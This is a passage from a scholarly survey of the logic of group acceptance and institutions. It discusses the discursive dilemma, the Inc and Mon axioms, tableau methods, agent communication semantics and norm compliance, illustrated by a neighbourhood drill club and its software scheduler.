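For a plain fact p, such as the drill's being reserved, [x!ψ]p is equivalent to p, because the announcement changes only what the agents accept. So after learning that Ben has signed, the members accept that the drill is reserved if and only if they already accept the club's booking rule, "if Ben has signed, the drill is reserved". Applying such equivalences repeatedly pushes the event operators inwards until they disappear, leaving a formula of the original logic. The axioms of the original logic and the reduction axioms are therefore complete, meaning that together they prove every formula that is true in all the models.

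Announcements can also end membership. Suppose the neighbours accept, as club members, that the drill is in the shed, and then learn from an announcement that it is not. The announcement removes every world accessible to them as members, so they accept ⊥ and no longer function as members. Real neighbours would drop the mistaken claim and remain in the club.

The other kind of event, the acceptance shift, can make agents function as members of an institution again. In a shift, written C:x↑ψ, the agents in C come to accept ψ in x. The shift makes worlds where ψ is true accessible to them, and afterwards they function as members of x, unless there are no such worlds. The neighbours can thus re-form the club by shifting to the claim that the drill is missing. A modeller who wants the club's rules to survive has to include them in ψ, since worlds where ψ is true may violate any rule that ψ leaves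 out. The 2008 workshop version of *On the dynamics of institutional agreements* had only announcements, with a discussion of joining at the end.

### Two ways out of the dilemma

Herzig, de Lima and Lorini use this richer logic to propose two ways out of the discursive dilemma, which Hakli and Negri describe and criticise. One is a premise-based procedure, in which the committee votes on mathematics and English and then uses the admission rule to infer the decision. The members' views on the two subjects and the rule itself are announced to the committee. The committee then stays consistent even if it accepts majority rule for both the premises and the conclusion.

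This is surprising, because the six steps above are valid in every model. If the committee still exists after the announcements, at least one of the premises must be false by then. That can happen because majority rules and reports of votes are statements about what members accept, and announcements change what members accept. Hakli and Negri find the result counterintuitive and attribute it to the technical choice to keep worlds in the model that the group no longer considers possible.

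The other solution relies on the difference between acceptance and belief. The committee accepts a proposition if and only if a majority of its members believe it. It also accepts the admission rule, but the members must not believe the rule. If they did, members 2 and 3 would infer that the student does not qualify, and the committee would accept that conclusion by majority. Hakli and Negri call this solution artificial because it is implausible that the people who apply the rule do not believe it. Their objection seems right, since a member might think the rule is bad but would still believe that it determines who qualifies.

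In Hakli and Negri's own, simpler proposal, the committee accepts majority rule only for the propositions it decides to put to the vote. The student gets in if the committee votes on mathematics and English, but not if it votes on admission. They don't present this as a solution to the dilemma itself, because the result still depends on the choice of procedure, and logic can only show what follows from each one.

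In this example, however, the restriction does not prevent a contradiction if the logic includes Inc. Suppose the committee votes only on mathematics and English. It accepts math, so by Inc it accepts that member 3 accepts math. It also accepts that member 3 accepts ¬math, and therefore that member 3 accepts ⊥. By the same reasoning about English, it accepts that member 2 accepts ⊥. Accepting ⊥ means accepting every formula, so both members count as accepting ¬math and form a majority for it. The committee therefore accepts both math and ¬math, even without the admission rule.

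### The member who dissents

Hakli and Negri find a similar problem with legislators. Suppose Ana and Ben, as the club's rule-making committee, limit loans to three days. Carla knows this, but as a member she still speaks and acts as if the limit were a week. Ana, Ben and Carla function together as members, and the three accept that Ana and Ben each accept the new limit. By the principle about legislators, the three accept the new limit. By Inc, Carla accepts it too. Since she also accepts that three days is not the limit, she accepts ⊥.

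With Mon, the description contradicts itself, because Carla must be functioning as a member if the three of them are. Anyone who wants to keep her in the club then has to deny that the three function together. Without Mon, the description is consistent, but Carla has stopped functioning as a member just by holding on to the old limit. It is also odd that the set of three still functions when it includes her.

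Neither result fits an ordinary club, which would treat Carla as a member who is breaking a rule and might fine her. The problem does not affect members who dislike the limit but keep to it, since they still accept it.

Hakli and Negri trace these difficulties to the acceptance operator's two meanings. In Unanim, Majority and the principle about legislators, A_{i:x} φ means something like "i votes for φ as the group's view", which describes i before the decision. In Inc, it means that i goes along with the group's view after the group has formed it. A member who loses a vote has different attitudes before and after it, but the single operator attributes both to the member at once. Unanim causes no contradiction only because nobody has to change position when everyone agrees, but Hakli and Negri still conclude that Unanim should not be an axiom alongside Inc.

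They see a choice between two logics. The first is for reasoning about what follows from existing group views. It keeps PAccess, NAccess, Inc and Mon, and drops every axiom that derives group views from individual ones. It suits software agents that keep track of one another's commitments. The second is for studying how groups reach their views. It keeps Unanim, Majority or the principle about legislators, and drops Inc. Someone who needs both has to separate the stages, either with a logic of time or change, or by giving the vote and its outcome different context labels.

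The different labels do work for the admissions committee. Let the contexts be "vote" and "result", and take three worlds:

- w1, where the student is good at both subjects and qualifies;
- w2, where the student is good only at mathematics and does not qualify;
- w3, where the student is good only at English and does not qualify.

From every world, let member i have access in the vote context only to wi, and let each larger set have access to the worlds of all its members. In the result context, let every set have access only to w1. All five axioms hold, including Mon. Majority rule for the two subjects now runs from one context to the other, as in:

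- A_{123:result} ((A_{1:vote} math ∧ A_{2:vote} math) → math).

The committee accepts as its result that the student qualifies. Members 2 and 3 accept that result and still function as members, and their votes remain recorded in the vote context. If the committee also accepted majority rule for the conclusion, the contradiction would rightly return, since it is the actual dilemma.

Porello separates individual from collective reasoning in another way, by changing the logic of "and". The substructural logics he uses, which restrict how often and how freely a proof may use its assumptions, have two connectives for "and". A group accepts φ ⊗ ψ if one coalition supports φ and a possibly different coalition supports ψ. It accepts φ & ψ only if a single coalition supports both. A majority of the admissions committee supports math and a different majority supports eng, so the committee accepts math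 ⊗ eng. It does not accept math & eng, because only member 1 supports both. If the admission rule requires math & eng, the committee can reject the student without contradicting itself.

Porello proves that majority rule preserves consistency for substantial parts of these logics, but they are weaker than the classical logic in which most people would write an admission rule. In his account, the group's attitude is an aggregate of its members' attitudes and needs no shared intention, so it differs from joint acceptance. The account therefore separates members' inferences from the group's, but it does not model a losing member who comes to accept the outcome.

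### Testing a specification for contradictions

The contradictions in this section take several steps to find, and a realistic institution has many more rules than a three-person committee. *Tableaux for Acceptance Logic* gives a method for automating the search by deciding whether a formula of the logic is satisfiable, meaning true at some world of some model. A tableau is a systematic attempt to build such a model. It starts from one world where the formula is true and adds the worlds and accessibility relations that the formula and the axioms require. It splits into branches where there are alternatives, and a branch closes when some proposition is both true and false at the same world. If every branch closes, the specification expressed by the formula contradicts itself. Otherwise, an open branch describes a model of the specification.

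Carla's case is short enough to do by hand, with a rule for legislators added. Let world 0 be one where Carla and the other two are as described above, and suppose that she functions as a member. Then she has access from world 0 to some world 1, where the new limit is not valid. By the condition for Inc, the three together also have access to world 1. Since the three accept that Ana and Ben each accept the new limit, Ana and Ben each accept it at world 1. The condition for legislators requires that Ana or Ben have access from world 1 to itself, so there are two branches. On both, the new limit is valid and not valid at world 1, so both branches close. Without Mon, one can drop the assumption that Carla functions as a member, and the search then ends in a model where she has access to no world.

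Hakli and Negri approach the same task with a sequent calculus, a system of rules for building proofs. Their calculus tests whether a formula is true in every model. It can therefore also test whether a specification is contradictory, because a specification is contradictory exactly when its negation is true in every model. The search for a proof starts from the formula and works backwards through the rules, and if it fails, it yields a model in which the formula is false. With an ordinary list of axioms, failing to find a proof does not show that there is none. The calculus includes rules for legislators, and Hakli and Negri use it to derive the discursive dilemma in full. Each extension of the logic needs a separate check of whether the search always ends.

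Hakli and Negri give two arguments that their calculus is complete. The first derives each axiom of Lorini and colleagues and is unproblematic. The second constructs models directly but assumes that every world is accessible from itself. This assumption implies that whatever a group accepts is true and that every set of agents functions in every institution, so it cannot be part of a logic in which the Ruritanian party accepts a false doctrine.

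## Specifying artificial agents as members of an institution

### A system that makes its own rules

Lorini and his colleagues had artificial agents in mind from the start. *Anchoring Institutions in Agents' Attitudes* defines "autonomous" by its Greek roots, *auto* (self) and *nomos* (law). A multi-agent system is autonomous in this sense if it can bind itself without norms specified by an outside designer, and if it maintains its institutions only through its agents' attitudes. *The logic of acceptance* adds that the system should also be able to create and change its institutions.

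The designer still lists the agents and contexts, picks any legislators, and writes the software. The language of the logic starts from finite lists of agents and contexts, so the agents can't invent an institution that isn't listed. They can only begin to function as members in a listed context where nobody did so before. An artificial agent accepts a proposition, in the sense used here, if it treats the proposition as true in its messages and operations.

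### A shared booking system

The drill club example, which applies Lorini and his colleagues' definitions but is not their own, can show what these choices involve. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla replace the sheet in the shed with an online booking system, x, which they run together with a software agent, the scheduler. The neighbours accept, singly and in every combination, a new rule that a booking lapses if nobody collects the drill within an hour. The scheduler does not accept the rule. It still treats uncollected bookings as valid and turns away anyone else who wants the drill.

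| Institution | Scheduler's position | Is the new rule in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | Functions as a member | No |
| Informal | Does not function as a member | Yes |
| Formal | Legislator | No |
| Formal | Not a legislator | Yes, if the legislators accept it |

In an informal institution, every non-empty set of agents has to accept the rule, and four agents form fifteen such sets. If the scheduler functions as a member, the set that contains only the scheduler is enough to block the rule. If the scheduler does not function as a member, that set vacuously accepts the rule, and by Mon so does every larger set that includes the scheduler, so only the seven sets of neighbours matter. A modeller who rejects Mon has to state separately that each of the eight sets that include the scheduler does not function.

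So one can't record the refusal first and settle membership later. The formula ¬A_{s:x} lapse, with s for the scheduler, already implies that the scheduler functions as a member, because in this logic a non-member accepts everything. A non-member's refusal has to appear elsewhere in the model, for instance in a description of what it does. The refusal may still matter in practice. If the scheduler controls the cabinet's lock, Carla may be entitled to the drill but unable to get it.

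The informal definition also has a weakness: the scheduler could block the rule even if the neighbours had never recognised the scheduler as a member, because an agent on its own has nobody else to recognise as a fellow member. A model with two worlds confirms this. Let the rule be in force at w1 but not at w2. From every world, let each set of neighbours have access only to w1, let the scheduler alone have access only to w2, and let every set containing both the scheduler and a neighbour have access to no world. All five axioms hold, and the rule is not true in x.

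People rarely claim to belong to a club they haven't joined, but a programmer could make any number of software agents do so. One fix is to count a set of agents as members only if it also functions together with the founding members.

In a formal institution with Ana and Ben as legislators, the rule remains valid despite the scheduler's refusal. But if the scheduler functions as a member and knows of the decision, the same contradictions arise as when Carla held on to the old limit on loans.

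Suppose instead the legislators are Ana and the scheduler. By Inc, they can accept the rule together only if the scheduler accepts it, so its refusal blocks the rule again. The logic also can't describe a day when the scheduler is down for maintenance, just as it can't describe a club between committees.

A norm of competence seems safer. Ana and Ben, as legislators, could let the scheduler decide only the order of bookings, much as the committee let Carla set the deposit. As with the deposit, they would need a way to find out what the scheduler has decided.

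### What the other members can know

When Herzig and Lorini add private beliefs to the logic, a group's members are always right about what the group accepts, but other agents may not be. If Ana and the scheduler together accept that Carla is first, Ana believes that they do. If the scheduler accepts it alone, the scheduler believes that it does, but Ana may have a false belief about this or none at all. The scheduler's beliefs stay private in either case, and it may treat Carla's booking as valid while predicting that she won't turn up.

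A group that includes the scheduler is, at least in theory, better protected from error about what the scheduler accepts. Suppose the four function together and accept that the scheduler accepts the lapse rule. By Inc, the scheduler accepts that it accepts the rule. If it did not in fact accept the rule, then by NAccess it would also accept that it did not. It would then accept a contradiction, and therefore everything that follows from one, including the rule. So the four can't be wrong about this, though the three neighbours can be if they accept the same thing without the scheduler.

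This result is uncomfortable for anyone specifying software, because people can easily assume that a program treats a rule as valid when it doesn't. The logic rules out that mistake once the program counts as functioning together with them. A careful modeller would check how the scheduler handles uncollected bookings before writing that the four function together.

Lorini's survey uses an example of two robots to show how hard it is to make information public in practice. A source of information warns the moving robots of a danger by emitting a red light. If both robots face the light but neither can see the other, each believes that there is danger but does not know whether the other does. If robot 1 can also see that robot 2 is facing the light, robot 1 believes that robot 2 believes there is danger, but robot 2 may not know that robot 1 has seen this. Common belief also requires every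 further level of belief about the other's beliefs. The robots can reach it if each perceives the light, perceives that the other perceives it, and so on, a condition that linguists call co-presence.

The condition also applies to virtual environments. If the scheduler emails each neighbour separately to say that Carla is first, each learns the order, but none learns that the others know it. A group message that lists its recipients shows who else was told, though somebody may not have read it. Herzig and Lorini's logic assumes that the members have already solved this problem.

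### Messages that don't depend on sincerity

Programs that exchange messages need an agreed meaning for each type of message. A widely used standard, FIPA-ACL, defines these meanings in terms of the sender's and receiver's beliefs and intentions. For example, an agent may inform another that something is true only if the sender believes it and does not believe that the receiver already has an opinion about it. In *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* (2006), Gaudou, Herzig and colleagues object that an outside observer generally can't determine an autonomous agent's mental attitudes. The observer therefore generally can't check whether, say, another company's scheduling program is obeying the standard.

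Their alternative uses grounded information. *Grounding and the expression of belief* (Gaudou, Herzig and Longin, 2006) defines information as grounded for a group if the members have publicly expressed it and accepted it as true, even if some privately disagree. Suppose the scheduler tells Ana, in front of all the neighbours, that the drill is free on Sunday. It is then grounded for the whole group that the scheduler believes this, intends Ana to believe it, and believes she does not believe it yet. The neighbours may privately think the scheduler is lying, but they can't deny that it has committed itself. As with the coworkers and their boss, a claim can be grounded for a pair while its opposite is grounded for a larger group that includes the pair.

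Gaudou and colleagues also prove that no agent can inform a group that something is already grounded for that group. An agent may inform others of a claim only if it is not yet grounded that the agent believes the claim and not yet grounded that it doesn't. But what is grounded for a group is public to all its members. If the claim is that something is grounded, the first condition therefore requires that it is not grounded and the second that it is, so both can't hold. This means the scheduler can't establish the lapse rule by telling the neighbours that they have all agreed to it. Software could still send such a message, but it would not count as informing under this definition.

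For Gaudou and colleagues, a request establishes only what the speaker wants. If Ana asks the scheduler to hold the drill for her, the scheduler has no commitment to her until it responds. In theories that define messages by social commitments, by contrast, asking someone to pass the salt typically gives the hearer a conditional commitment to pass it.

Lorini, Longin and Gaudou use acceptance again to analyse promises. Carole Adam and three co-authors describe their proposal in a paper in the workshop volume *Declarative Agent Languages and Technologies* (2009). If the scheduler informs Ana that it will hold the drill for her, and Ana intends it to do so, this counts as a promise in the institution of ordinary communication, and the scheduler is obliged to hold the drill. If the two also accept, as members of that institution, that the scheduler has promised and that Ana wants the drill held,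 the scheduler has a social commitment towards her.

Adam and her colleagues instead build on institutional powers, and turn several of FIPA's conditions into rules that an agent can break. A seller that repeats its prices to a buyer who already has them breaks a rule and may be sanctioned, but the message still takes effect. Adam, Herzig and colleagues implemented this account in agents for a prototype business-to-business trading platform. The prototype shows that software can use institutional definitions of messages, but not that it can use the logic of acceptance.

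### Following a rule and complying with it

If the scheduler releases uncollected bookings after an hour, its behaviour alone doesn't show why. According to Lorini's survey, a norm can affect an agent's decision only if the agent recognises it, meaning the agent believes that the norm exists and that not conforming would be a violation. An agent *follows* a norm if it chooses an action knowing that the action conforms to the norm. It *complies* with the norm if it has the goal of conforming.

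Compliance can be moral or opportunistic. Moral compliance comes from the agent's values and does not depend on its desires, as when someone pays taxes because honesty matters to them. Opportunistic compliance comes from a desire to avoid a sanction or unwelcome social consequences. Lorini's example is a European who avoids eating with their fingers because other people would disapprove.

Three versions of the scheduler illustrate the differences. The first releases bookings early to keep the drill in use. It knows that this happens to conform to the rule, but would stop if early release no longer kept the drill busy. The second aims to conform because the neighbours would otherwise replace it, and would stop if they no longer checked. The third has conformity to the club's rules among its values and would carry on in both situations. All three behave identically while demand is high and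 the neighbours are watching, so telling them apart requires varying those conditions.

The acceptance operator does not separate these cases, because A_{s:x} φ records that the scheduler treats φ as true but not why. Lorini wrote in 2017 that no formal model captured the distinctions. His list of publications (2023) includes later work on agents that plan according to moral values, such as *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), but none of the papers it lists from 2019 onwards has norm compliance in its title. Besides moral values, a model of these distinctions would need to include desires and sanctions, and a way to work out whether the agent would still aim to conform without them.

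On David Lewis's account, a regularity of behaviour is a convention only if the people in a population expect one another to conform to it and commonly believe that they do. Evolutionary models of convention describe how agents come to coordinate by learning how others play and adjusting their own strategies. Lorini observes that conventions in these models are mere regularities, because the agents have no beliefs, and that nobody had yet reconciled the two approaches.

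If researchers reward a population of language models for choosing the same word, and the models converge on one, the result shows that they can coordinate. It does not show that each model expects the others to choose that word, still less that the models accept a rule as members of an institution. It would be better evidence of acceptance if the models cited the rule, corrected an agent that deviated from it, and set it aside when acting in a different institution.

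### Machines in human institutions

Lorini's survey begins by predicting societies in which people deal every day with autonomous cars, robotic assistants for the elderly and robotic companions for learners. Its account of institutions does not explain what would make such a machine a member of a human institution. The axioms treat all agents alike, so the logic allows machine members, but the modeller has to decide which machines count as agents and how many there are. That decision can determine the outcome under majority rule. If the scheduler runs as four copies and each counts as an agent, they can outvote the three neighbours.

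The survey also leaves open who controls what a machine accepts. Suppose the scheduler accepts the lapse rule, and a month later its manufacturer updates it to treat uncollected bookings as valid again. If the club is informal and the scheduler functions as a member, this change in one agent's attitude is enough to repeal the rule that day, even though none of the neighbours has changed their mind and the manufacturer does not belong to the club. The system still seems to be autonomous by the definition in *Anchoring Institutions in Agents' Attitudes*, because the manufacturer has changed an agent's attitude without imposing a norm on the system.
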